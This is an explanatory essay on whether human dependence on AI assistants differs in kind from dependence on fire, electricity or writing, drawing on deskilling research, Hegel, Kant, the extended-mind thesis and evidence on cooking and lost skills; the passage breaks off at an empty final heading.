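# Is depending on AI different from depending on fire or electricity?

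## What it means to depend on a tool

People have depended on technology since they began to cook with fire. Most now depend on electricity too, and a growing number rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for mental work they used to do themselves. Ethicists disagree about whether depending on AI is a new kind of dependence. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, argues in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025) that it is. People do need fire and electricity, he wrote, but "intelligence dependency is another thing entirely."

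He is thinking mostly of AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that run on language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text. Assistants now answer questions, write prose and software, and work as agents with continuing responsibilities. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Dependence, use and addiction

To depend on something is to rely on it so heavily that an important activity gets much worse, or stops, without it. "Important" and "much worse" are matters of degree, so dependence has no sharp starting point.

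Green's contrast requires two narrower terms. Tool dependence means depending on a thing for a physical capability or a narrow, well-understood task. Intelligence dependence means depending on an artificial system for reasoning, judgement or skill. A calculator does a kind of reasoning, but it counts as a tool because that reasoning is so narrow and well understood. Using separate terms doesn't prove that the two kinds of dependence differ in any way that matters.

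How often people use a thing is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. Someone with a severe allergy may use an adrenaline injector once in ten years and owe her life to it, while someone who asks a chatbot for a joke every morning would hardly miss it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, graded reliance on AI by how well users could function without it. At the lowest grade, AI is one resource among many and the user functions normally without it. The next grade is habitual checking with some discomfort when the assistant is missing, followed by real difficulty in functioning. At the highest grade, which appeared in more than one conversation in ten thousand, the user cannot get through the day without it. However, a language model identified these signs of reliance from transcripts, and the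 study did not test what happened when users lost access to the assistant.

Addiction, unlike dependence, is a matter of self-control. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compulsive use that continues despite the harm it does. A surgeon depends on electric light without craving it, while a gambler may crave a slot machine even though no important activity would suffer if the casino closed. The paper also distinguishes overreliance, which is trusting a system beyond its abilities. The 119 software practitioners surveyed mostly described useful, everyday dependence, and reports that suggested addiction were less common. But the paper's notion of dependence is broader than the one above. It includes repeated use out of convenience and routine, so some of those practitioners might have managed well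 without AI.

In ordinary speech, people do not distinguish between these meanings of dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described AI dependence in terms of constant use, handing over tasks and losing ability, and some also mentioned distress when the chatbot was unavailable.

### Losing a skill, gaining a capacity, saving an effort

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because something else now does the work. A driver who could once cross her city from memory, but can't after ten years of using GPS, has been deskilled. Whether she should mind is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues argue that a navigator who stops steering by the stars and uses GPS instead loses a skill but no power over her own life. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI at work, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report a related term, never-skilling,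 for learners who have the machine from the start and so never acquire the skill.

Sometimes people depend on a tool for a new capacity, something that no human could do before. No human voice could carry across an ocean, so the telephone replaced no skill, and nobody can step in when the line fails. Green makes the same point about AI that works through amounts of data too large for any person. He writes that nobody loses out when such a system arrives, but the job cannot get done without it. He calls this "dependency", in contrast to deskilling. A thoroughly deskilled person also depends on the machine, so it is simpler to call both cases dependence and keep the difference in view.

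Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Offloading items from memory* gives the example of a grocery list. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) quotes a slightly broader definition by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, which includes any physical action that reduces mental work, even counting on one's fingers. Offloading need not lead to deskilling. A shopper who forgets the eggs because she left her list at home may still have as good a memory as she did before she started writing lists. It depends on what is offloaded, though. A student who has an assistant solve every exercise misses the practice the exercises are meant to provide.

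### The loss on withdrawal

Someone's work can get worse without a tool for two reasons. She may just lack something useful, like a carpenter without a power saw, or years of using the tool may have left her less able than she would otherwise be. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) warns against mistaking the first for the second. Simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

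Let A be performance with the tool. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task when the tool is not available. Let U0 be the unaided performance of someone who never used the tool, and U1 the unaided performance of someone who has relied on it. The loss on withdrawal is then:

A − U1 = (A − U0) + (U0 − U1)

The first part, A − U0, is the benefit the user forgoes without the tool, and it is positive for any useful tool. The second part, U0 − U1, is the skill the user has lost.

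A hypothetical translator scores 90 with AI and 60 without it after years of use, but would have scored 70 had she never used it. If she lost the AI, her score would drop 30 points, 20 from losing its benefit and 10 from the skill she lost while using it.

This idea predates chatbots. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which people get while using it, from effects *of* it, which remain when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates this with a pianist who keeps better time while a metronome is ticking and may or may not do so afterwards. If the pianist's unaided timing does improve, the second part of the formula, lost skill, is negative. Likewise, if the translator had studied the AI's corrections and now scored 75 unaided, her lost skill would be −5, and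 withdrawing the AI would lower her score by only 15 points.

U0 is the hard quantity to estimate, because nobody can observe the life in which she never used AI. Her own old score is a poor substitute because it leaves out what she would have learned since then without AI. Suppose she scored 55 in the year she took up the AI. Measured against that score, she has gained 5 points, but ordinary practice would have gained her 15. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore compare a history of AI use with some other history over the same period, which in an experiment means a control group. Riva and colleagues ask whether a firm's teams would do as well as they did before adopting their assistant if it stopped working for a week. That is a good question for a manager, but it also leaves out how much the teams might have improved without the assistant.

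U1 is easier to measure but still easy to misread. As Riva and colleagues point out, people who have just lost a tool may do badly because they are annoyed or haven't settled into another way of working. In that case, a test on the first day will exaggerate how much skill they have lost. A low U1 may also mean that people never learned the skill, which is called never-skilling. A high A doesn't imply a high U1. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, forecasts based on people's scores with AI were higher than their later unaided scores.

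In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had people practise fraction arithmetic, some with an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without it. The group with the plain assistant got 77% right in practice and 62% on the test. The group that never had AI got 65% on the test. By the formula, the group with the plain assistant lost 15 points, of which 12 were benefit forgone and 3 were lost skill. With about 140 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the 3 points could easily be chance. The 12 is probably a little high, since the group without AI also did better in practice (68%) than on the test.

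### Five other respects in which dependences differ

For the telephone call across an ocean, U0 and U1 are both zero. Nobody has lost any skill, yet the dependence is total, so the split between benefit and skill is not enough to compare dependences. They also differ in breadth, available substitutes, recovery time, whether anyone understands the tool, and who controls it. The placements below are rough and assume a household in a rich country.

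| | Stove | Power grid | Calculator | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Cooking | Nearly everything in the house, and most services outside it | Arithmetic | Writing, programming, study, advice, and more each year |
| Substitutes | Microwave, cold food, a neighbour | Batteries and generators, for some uses and for a while | Pencil and paper, a phone | A rival assistant, a colleague, one's own effort |
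| Time to recover | Days, for a repair or a new stove | Usually hours; weeks after severe damage | Minutes to replace; longer to relearn long division | Minutes to switch service; unknown for lost skill |
| Does anyone understand it? | Yes, any fitter | Yes, engineers between them | Yes, completely | In part: developers know how they built it, often not why it gave a particular answer |
| Who controls it? | The household, apart from the fuel | Utilities and regulators | Its owner | Usually the company that runs it |

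Time to recover can mean the time until a tool comes back or the time until people learn to do without it. For a stove, only the first matters much, but for an AI assistant the second could be far longer. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict that, when AI is taken away, unaided performance need not recover at the same rate it declined. The paper offers this prediction for others to test.

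Providers also have different kinds of control over the tools people depend on. An electricity company can cut a household off, but it can't decide what the household cooks. A calculator's maker has no control over it after selling it. A company that runs an AI assistant can both withdraw it and change its answers from one day to the next. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer avoids most of this control, but she has to maintain the model herself.

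In most rows of the table, the AI assistant resembles at least one other technology. The electric grid, for example, is at least as broad and at least as far outside the user's control. The assistant comes closest to being unique in the row on understanding, and Green relies on this difference. He argues that when people delegate a job to another person, somebody still knows how to do it and can explain it, but nobody can take that for granted with AI.

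### Three positions

Much of the dispute is about how much each row should count. Green takes the first position, that depending on intelligence differs in kind from depending on a tool, because people who hand over their reasoning and judgement hand over what they use to run their lives.

Others see dependence on AI as the continuation of an old pattern. Writing and calculators also took over mental work, without harming people's minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews that record and calls it an open empirical question whether generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, breaks the pattern.

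On a third view, what matters is whose will a person depends on, not whether the tool is fire, electricity or AI. This view rests on two ideas from moral and political philosophy. Autonomy means governing one's own beliefs, choices and actions, though accounts differ on what that requires. In republican political theory, domination means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if the other never uses it. By that standard, a family that depends on an unregulated electricity monopoly could be worse off than a translator who does all her work with an AI model running on her own computer.

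## The case that depending on AI is different in kind

Green made this case before ChatGPT existed, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2020), a list of sixteen challenges whose thirteenth is "Dependency on AI." He conceded there that dependence on technology almost defines the human species. Stones, sticks and fur clothes have given way to more complex and fragile things, he wrote, and losing electricity can now be a medical emergency. But he still held that "there is no dependence like intelligence dependence." The 2025 essay reaches the same conclusion and adds most of the argument for it.

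Together the two texts yield an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. When people delegate a job to AI and not to each other, perhaps no human still knows how to do it.
2. AI is general enough that it could take over nearly all the means by which people get what they want.
3. People would then contribute nothing but their wants.
4. AI can also shape those wants.
5. People would therefore neither choose their goals freely nor be able to reach them without AI. Fire and electricity have never put anyone in that position.

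Green's argument is about a possible future in which people have lost every skill that AI can replace and also rely on AI for everything they could never do themselves. Cars take them where they want to go, and text appears when they ask for it. A few "architects" know how to direct the systems, but each only in one field. Green accepts that most single trades of skill for convenience, or of independence for a new ability, are probably worth making, but he objects to where people end up if they make all of them.

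### Parents, children and guardians

In 2020 Green compared intelligence dependence to a child's dependence on an adult. Children, and some old people whose minds are declining, rely on the middle-aged to think for them. If the middle-aged came to rely on AI for guidance, Green wrote, the only adults left would be "AI adults". A malfunction would then leave people like lost children, unable to look after themselves or their technology. He sees a small version of this when someone's phone dies and they lose their map.

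The comparison to a child's reliance on her parents is awkward for him, because it means that relying on another's intelligence is far older than electricity and that everybody has done it. A society in which no human fills the adult's place would be new, but that is a claim about everyone at once, and one person's use of an assistant is poor evidence for it. A woman who lets AI manage her savings may be no more childlike than a neighbour who uses an accountant, since both can fire their adviser and a child can't fire her parents.

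Adults have long relied on each other's judgement too. Immanuel Kant complained about this in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), where he defined immaturity as the "inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance." He blamed laziness and cowardice when people have the understanding but don't use it. People find it comfortable, he wrote, to let a book replace their own thinking, a pastor act as their conscience and a physician decide what they eat, and guardians are always ready to take on the work.

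In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risks of Infantilization*, Frank (2023) applies Kant's complaint to AI. He imagines a friend who checks every decision with a partner, from where to have lunch to how to vote. Frank thinks this is a problem even if the partner's advice is always good, because acting on one's own best judgement is a foundation of self-respect. He expects personal AI assistants to put many people in the same position.

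Kant's examples count against a sharp break between AI and what came before, since a book or a pastor was enough to produce the condition he described. They also show that taking advice isn't the problem, because someone can consult a physician or a chatbot and remain mature. But the people Kant criticized still had their understanding and needed only the courage to use it. Green fears that years of delegating could wear away the understanding as well, so that courage would no longer be enough.

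### Enslaved masters

In a second, grimmer comparison, Green writes that people who rely on AI for everything become "enslaved masters". The phrase draws on G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), in which two self-conscious beings fight because each wants the other to recognise it as free. One of them, afraid of death, gives in and becomes the other's slave. The master's victory leaves him dependent on the slave to do his work and recognised only by someone he looks down on.

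Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who taught Hegel to a generation of French thinkers, read this as a story about human history. According to the New World Encyclopedia, Kojève's master becomes irrelevant, merely consuming what the slave produces, and the slave triumphs because he works. Boucher (1998) quotes Kojève calling mastery "an existential impasse". Green concludes from this reading that the master depends on the slave physically as well as psychologically, because without the slave nothing gets done. AI's users would likewise choose goals but have no way to reach them on their own.

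The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh had already applied Hegel's story to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He argued that the main problem is that people remain masters, not that robots will enslave them, as the old warning has it. He thought automation threatens to make people vulnerable, alienated and automated masters. He defined work as mixing one's labour with nature. On his account, repairing an automated system counts as work because it takes know-how, but supervising one doesn't. He also noted that a surgeon who operates through a robot still performs much of the action herself. By that measure, a programmer who takes apart and fixes an AI assistant's code is better placed than one who accepts whatever runs, though both might be stuck without the assistant.

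The part of Hegel's story about recognition probably doesn't carry over to AI. Most people want work from an assistant and don't care whether it recognises them as free. The psychiatrist and philosopher Frantz Fanon observed the same of some real slave-owners. Saunders, in *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), quotes his remark that the master he has in mind wants from the slave "not recognition but work." *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* defends a closer fit between machines and Hegel's second person, citing soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives for them. This is good evidence that the soldiers were attached to their robots, but not that they wanted a robot to acknowledge their freedom.

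That leaves the master's need for the slave's work. Saunders grants that this is real dependence, unlike the thin sense in which a passer-by who kicks Saunders's bicycle "depends" on him for a bicycle to kick. But it defeats the master only if he wanted complete independence, and he might be happy without it. Saunders also says the master might be able to do the work himself and just prefer not to. Similarly, AI is a convenience for someone who has it write all her letters but could write them just as well herself. Without it, she would have to spend some evenings writing them.

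Cunniff, in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, rejects the reading of Hegel that rests on dependence. He argues that the master's mistake is to make complete control over a "living tool" his highest aim, so that, like King Midas, he ends up treasuring something he regards as a mere means. People could make the same mistake with AI without depending on it.

The analogy has a bigger gap. Saunders concludes that the master's chief wrong is dominating another person, whatever this does to the master himself. Depending on AI involves no comparable wrong unless AI systems can be wronged. Coeckelbergh also questioned the talk of masters and slaves after building an argument on it. He thought it more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job. *Recasting the master–slave dialectic* (2025) similarly applies Hegel to the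 data workers who help make generative AI safe for its users.

So Green needs another reason why dependence is bad even for people who are content with it, and he appeals to dignity. He writes that if we saw people trying to sell themselves into slavery, we would owe it to them to stop them, even though they were willing. I suspect most readers would agree about slavery.

Slavery is terrible because someone else commands the slave and the slave can't leave. Dependence on AI puts people under someone's command only if somebody uses the AI that way, and people can't leave it only if they can't recover the abilities they gave up.

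### Losing skills and losing capacities

Shannon Vallor, another philosopher of technology, gave a better reason in a 2015 article on moral deskilling. Knowing when to be blunt with a friend, or when an emergency justifies breaking a promise, takes practice, and people who stop making such decisions get worse at them. Green illustrates the general point with pilots, who fly take-offs and landings by hand to keep the skill, although the autopilot could do both. If AI began to make ethical and political decisions, Green warned in 2020, people would become worse at ethics and politics just when their power had made those decisions most important. Vallor herself left the outcome open, and her article's title mentions upskilling as well as deskilling.

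Technical researchers have paid the subject little attention. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found no work on deskilling.

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, distinguishes skills from what she calls core human capacities. Losing a skill such as basket-weaving, or even coding, may be harmless, since new tools have always made some skills obsolete and freed people to learn others. The core capacities are those for knowing and reasoning, for creating, for moral and caring relationships, and for willing, by which she means making an effort and persevering. She thinks a good life consists largely in developing and using these capacities. Reaching the summit of Everest is much more of an achievement for someone who climbed it than for someone who came by helicopter.

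People develop capacities slowly, through practice and mistakes, and usually with others who teach them both how to do something and why it is worth doing. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few opportunities for this kind of learning and discourages people from looking for more. Her main example is an AI assistant that organises its user's days, career or search for a partner. The user may become "a plan-follower rather than a plan-former", even if the plans are good and suit them. They respond to suggestions, where they would once have decided what to do and fitted it in with their other commitments. If a plan fails, they can blame the assistant and learn nothing. An assistant built to give advice also keeps giving it, whereas a good human mentor, like a parent, eventually steps back.

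Ferdman doesn't expect willpower to solve this, because few people would use such an assistant to wean themselves off it. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) makes a similar point about the duty to develop one's faculties, which it traces through Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and Motsamai Molefe. It argues that communities and states have to provide the conditions for individuals to exercise their faculties.

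People with a different idea of the good life may not be persuaded by this argument. A tourist who only wanted the view from Everest would not mind arriving by helicopter. Green himself wondered in 2020 whether handing intelligence to machines might teach people that caring and love matter more to being human. But Ferdman thinks that AI assistants can crowd out the friendships in which people learn to care.

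Her distinction between skills and capacities also doesn't match exactly the one between electricity and AI. She counts smartphones and social media among the threats to capacities, whereas an AI system that spots weeds for a farmer threatens a skill at most. And she accepts that someone who lets an assistant plan their day but uses their own judgement elsewhere may lose nothing important.

Still, weakened judgement is harder to notice than a fire that has gone out. A woman without a fire feels cold, but she can only detect that her judgement has weakened by using that same judgement. Ferdman adds that people who have developed a capacity only shallowly never learn to value it at its best, so they have little reason to develop it further. Such a loss could go uncorrected for years. It is also easy to allege but hard to demonstrate, which is a reason to want measurements before believing that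 it is widespread.

### Means, breadth and know-how

Green's argument is easiest to attack where he infers that people who lose the means to reach their ends also lose their freedom. A family in a Norwegian winter can't keep warm without fire or electricity. Like AI's users as Green describes them, they have a want they can't satisfy on their own. Most people in rich countries couldn't grow their own food or purify their own water either. If needing help to reach one's ends were slavery, nearly everyone in a modern economy would have been enslaved long before AI.

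A defender of Green can reply that intelligence differs from other means because people use it to find an alternative when one of them fails. If the heating breaks, the family can move into one room, burn the furniture or go next door. If they had lost the ability to work that out, every other breakdown would be more dangerous. This is a good reason to treat dependence on AI for intelligence separately, and it makes sense of Green's lost children. But it applies only to people who have lost a general ability to solve problems, and someone who can't do her taxes without AI may still have that ability.

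Because AI can take over so many kinds of tasks, depending on it might weaken people's general ability to reason, not just particular skills. People exercise reasoning only by reasoning about something in particular. A person who stops doing arithmetic still reasons when she writes, plans a trip or argues with her brother. If AI takes over the writing and planning too, she has fewer occasions to reason. Electricity has just as wide a range of uses, but running a fridge on it doesn't take away practice in making decisions. Ferdman doesn't object to the washing machine, which spares people drudgery. She worries about automating writing, searching, planning, navigation and decision-making all together, because people may then have no other activities that make up for what they lose in each.

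This is a difference of degree. In the abstract of a talk, Ferdman calls AI "uniquely positioned to accelerate deskilling", and accelerating deskilling means causing more of it, faster. A difference of degree can still matter enormously. Losing one of ten wells is an inconvenience for a village, but losing the last one leaves it without water. The problem for Green's argument is that this contrast is between delegating some things and delegating nearly everything. People can use AI without delegating nearly everything, just as many still run although cars are faster.

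Depending on AI could also be different in kind if it leads to the loss of human know-how. A patient who can't set a broken bone relies on a doctor who can, and that knowledge is safe as long as AI is only used alongside doctors. Rousse and Scapini, in the *Journal of Expertise*, describe how it might disappear. Experts increasingly direct AI systems, which takes good judgement, but the same systems may remove the junior jobs in which people acquire that judgement. A profession could then lose its know-how as its experts retire, because nobody would have trained to replace them.

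That would be a serious loss even if every customer were satisfied. However, crafts have died out before, and a society can prevent this by continuing to train people. Where AI provides a new capacity, there was no know-how to lose. People have also relied before on things that nobody could explain. They cooked with fire long before anyone understood combustion, but they knew how to light a fire and stop it spreading. This suggests that Green should worry less about a lack of explanations than about a lack of control.

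### The reach into wants

Unlike a stove, an AI assistant might influence what its owner wants, such as whether to become a nurse. Green lists surveillance, recommendations, nudges and addiction as ways AI can twist people's desires until they want what is useful to some company or government. He adds that if people have nothing left but their wants, wanting the wrong things will make them horribly efficient at doing harm.

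But people have always shaped each other's wants. Advertisers do it for money, parents do it out of love, and Kant's pastor acts as another person's conscience. Green himself wrote in 2020 that the makers of apps, not the AI, choose to trap users. If so, his complaint is about some people's power over others, a theme that goes back at least to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. It would be much weaker against an assistant that nobody used to manipulate anyone.

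The best reply is that people often find out what they want by trying to get it, which matters even if an AI never manipulates anyone. Suppose a student sets out to become a surgeon, hates the operating theatre, discovers that she likes statistics and ends up in public health. If an assistant had made it easy to reach her first goal, she would have got what she asked for and never learned that she wanted something else. Hegel saw a similar benefit in the slave's work. Arthur, a scholar of Marx and Hegel, notes that Hegel defined work as "desire held in check", and suggests that the master is the real slave because his appetites rule him. Ferdman draws on philosophers who think that people become who they are partly by planning their lives, so nobody can leave that planning to a tool and stay the same person.

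Green supposes that people who gave up all their means would keep their "initial wants". On this view they would, and this would be a problem because, with nothing to test them, those wants would never change.

The strongest reason to think that dependence on AI can differ in kind from dependence on electricity is that AI can deliberate for people, even if its makers mean well. Electric light changed what people wanted to do with their evenings, but it didn't make their decisions for them. A pastor or a domineering parent could, so the contrast with fire is better supported than any claim that such dependence is new. The contrast also applies to only some uses of AI. For example, a student might ask an assistant why surgery could be a mistake for her, and think harder as a result.

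Ferdman would like companies to design assistants with that in mind. She suggests time limits, unexpected recommendations and encouragement to spend time with other people. Users can already ask an assistant for most of this, but she doubts that people with little experience of planning their own lives will think to ask.

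## The case that AI continues an old pattern of dependence

People who see AI as continuing an old pattern of dependence can start with fire, the tame example in Green's contrast. Humanity might not last long without any fire, even though a single household can manage without a stove.

### Dependence on fire

Richard Wrangham, a Harvard primatologist, is the best-known defender of the idea that cooking shaped the human body. Wrangham and Carmody (2010), in *Human Adaptation to the Control of Fire*, explain that cooking softens food and lets people digest more of it. In experiments, the gain was 12 to 35% for starches and 45 to 78% for egg protein. Human intestines are only about 60% of the size expected for a primate of our weight, and our molars are small too. Wrangham and Carmody think that once our ancestors could count on cooked food, large guts wasted energy and natural selection shrank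 them. They trace the change to *Homo erectus*, an early human that appeared almost two million years ago with smaller teeth and probably a smaller gut than its ancestors. *Homo erectus* also seems to have slept on the ground, where it would have needed fire to keep lions away.

If this is right, fire weakened the human gut in roughly the way critics fear AI will weaken the mind. Distant ancestors who had never cooked could live on raw food. Humans today can't, and nobody can recover the ability by practising.

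*Consequences of a long-term raw food diet on body weight and menstruation* (1999) surveyed 513 people in Germany who had eaten diets at least 70% raw for an average of 3.7 years. The men had lost an average of 9.9 kg and the women 12 kg. A quarter of the women were underweight, and about 30% of those under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. Wrangham and Carmody put that figure at about half for women who ate only raw food. The people surveyed had blenders and could buy farmed food from around the world, so foragers eating raw wild food would probably do worse.

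The survey is limited because it relied on a questionnaire and some people may have chosen the diet to lose weight. But Wrangham and Carmody also know of no one who has lived on raw wild food for more than a few weeks, and of no population that has ever done so.

It is less clear when this dependence began. Wrangham conceded in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic* (2017) that archaeologists have found little evidence of fire from before about 400,000 years ago, and that "no solution is satisfactory" at present. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* calculates that early humans could have fed a large brain on raw food by foraging for five or six hours a day.

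Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, think early humans first wanted fire to preserve and guard meat rather than to cook it. They estimate that hunting large animals yielded about 16,000 calories an hour, against 1,400 for gathering plants. Cooking would have added only about 1,200 calories an hour to the meat, too little to justify the work of keeping a fire going. But a dead hippopotamus could feed 25 people for three weeks if they kept it from rotting and kept hyenas away, and fire helps with both. The hunting estimate is very rough because it rests on just eight records of recent hunts with bows or spears. Their disagreement with Wrangham is about the distant past, so even if they are right, raw food is no easier to live on today.

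People also did not always know how to make the fire they used. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) identified burnt bones from deep inside a South African cave that are between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old. They think early humans probably took fire from wildfires, carried it home and kept it until it went out. The oldest known evidence of anyone making fire is only a little over 400,000 years old. It comes from Barnham in Suffolk, where archaeologists found heated clay, shattered flint hand axes and two small pieces of iron pyrite, according to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025). Pyrite gives off sparks when it hits flint.

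Some foragers in recent times reportedly couldn't make fire. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) lists five such groups. The Onge of the Andaman Islands and the Yuquí of Bolivia collected natural fire and kept it burning for as long as they could. Anyone whose fire went out borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour. The Sirionó, also of Bolivia, said they used to know how to make fire by friction but had forgotten. If all their fires went out, they raided a nearby settlement for more. The Northern Aché of Paraguay remembered only parts of the method, although the Southern Aché could still use it. The Warlpiri of central Australia relied entirely on factory-made matches.

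The list comes from a survey of 93 groups, which counted a skill as missing only if an ethnographer had explicitly said so. Ethnographers can still be wrong, and historians have challenged a similar claim about the Aboriginal people of Tasmania. But if even a few of these reports are right, some people have relied for warmth and food on fire they couldn't make.

They weren't helpless, though. Keeping a fire alive takes dry wood, shelter and a lot of attention, and moving it to a new camp also takes skill. The Warlpiri were probably closest to someone who relies on an AI assistant, because they needed a product from distant factories they had no say over.

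### Writing and the extended mind

Green could accept all of this, since he objects to dependence for thought, but that kind of dependence is old too. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will trust marks outside themselves and stop using their memories. They will read about many things, learn nothing and have "the show of wisdom without the reality".

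Thamus was probably right about memory. Few people today could recite an epic poem, and most don't mind. He didn't foresee how much people would do with writing, including mathematics too long for anyone to hold in their head. This is a good precedent for the continuity view, but it is only one. People like to retell warnings that look foolish in hindsight, so a list of famous false alarms is a poor guide to whether the next warning is false.

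Socrates' other complaint fits AI less well. He says written words seem intelligent, but they always give the same answer when questioned and can't defend themselves. An AI assistant can explain a sentence in five different ways and respond to an objection, which makes it a better teacher than a scroll. This flexibility may also make it easier for a student to mistake the assistant's explanation for her own understanding.

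Socrates did allow that an old man might write things down as a defence against forgetfulness. Two modern philosophers went further and argued that such notes can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine three people who have to judge whether a shape will fit into a slot, as in the computer game Tetris. The first rotates the shape in her head. The second can press a button to rotate it on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. The argument goes like this:

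1. The first person's mental rotation is thinking.
2. The implant does the same job inside the third person's head, so using it is thinking too.
3. The button and screen do the same job as the implant, except that they are outside the head.
4. Nobody can dismiss them for that reason alone, because whether thinking stops at the skull is the very question at issue.
5. So using the button to judge the fit is also thinking.

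The parity principle in philosophy is the rule that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Tetris is a fairly realistic example. Players need about 300 milliseconds to choose the button and turn a shape, compared with about 1,000 to turn it mentally, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit.

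Clark and Chalmers then make the same argument about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also had the belief before he looked it up. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has 51st Street written in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

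Otto might lose his notebook, but Clark and Chalmers point out that brains fail too, for example when people are asleep or drunk. The notebook only has to be generally there when Otto needs it.

People depend on their own memory without considering it a threat to their freedom. If an assistant can be part of someone's mind, depending on it might be no more of a threat. Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he wrote that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* traces the habit of thinking with tools back to ancestors who counted with notches in bone. But according to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services will be vulnerable if those services fail.

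However, not everything people consult is part of their minds. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, reviews three conditions that Clark has used for counting a resource as part of the mind. The resource must be reliably available, its user must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to access. Smart points out that Otto's notebook contains his addresses, whereas a phone may only fetch them, so it can be nearly useless without a connection.

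The condition about automatic acceptance is a bigger problem for AI. Otto wrote his notebook entries himself and has no reason to check them. AI assistants make mistakes, so someone who accepted everything an assistant told her would be overrelying on it. By Clark's conditions, the assistant becomes part of her mind only once she stops checking its answers. That gives her a good reason to keep it outside her mind and question it, so the comparison with memory no longer helps her.

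### Knowledge and skills that nobody has alone

People also rely on each other's thinking. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even experts have to trust reasoning they can't check. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more work than one person could do in a lifetime, and it needed so many specialities that some authors couldn't have judged how others reached their part of the result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows it. He thought it was sometimes more rational to defer to someone else than to think for oneself.

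A patient who accepts an AI's reading of her blood test is in a similar position to one who accepts a haematologist's, because neither can follow the reasoning. But Hardwig's physicists trusted colleagues who had the evidence, and Green argued that with AI, nobody may have it. The patient can still rely on the AI's track record, which might well be enough for a blood test. A track record would be much less useful for a question that nobody has answered before.

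In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mostly to what groups learn and pass on over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo without preparing it properly, and it did them little good. Local people knew how to prepare it, and they didn't need to know why their method worked. If Henrich is right, people never had the individual self-sufficiency that AI is said to threaten.

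Groups can lose skills too. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many elders among the Polar Inuit of Greenland. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues recount that when European explorers reached the Inuit a few decades later, the Inuit remembered kayaks and bows but no longer knew how to make them. Henrich argues that small and isolated groups are especially likely to lose skills because they have fewer experts to learn from.

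But in a mathematical model by Arinyo i Prats and colleagues, the number of experts mattered less than how regularly they practised. The model is about Neanderthals who used wildfire to light their campfires. While nobody uses the skill, the number of experts falls exponentially from its maximum, N, at a rate λ. It returns to N as soon as someone uses the skill again, but if it falls below one, the group has lost the skill for good. It follows that the longest gap the group can survive is:

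t = ln(N) / λ

With 10 experts and a made-up forgetting rate of 0.5 a year, the group can survive a gap of 4.6 years. With 100 experts, it can survive 9.2 years. Having ten times as many experts only doubles that time, and halving the forgetting rate would do the same. In the model, irregular gaps did the most damage.

Suppose the same formula applied to surgeons, although they differ from Neanderthals and can consult textbooks. If all the surgeons at a hospital let machines do the operating, 40 of them would retain the skill only 1.6 times as long as 10 would. So it is only partly reassuring that skills belong to groups. A society can safely leave surgery to a few people as long as they keep operating.

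### Which thinking to hand over

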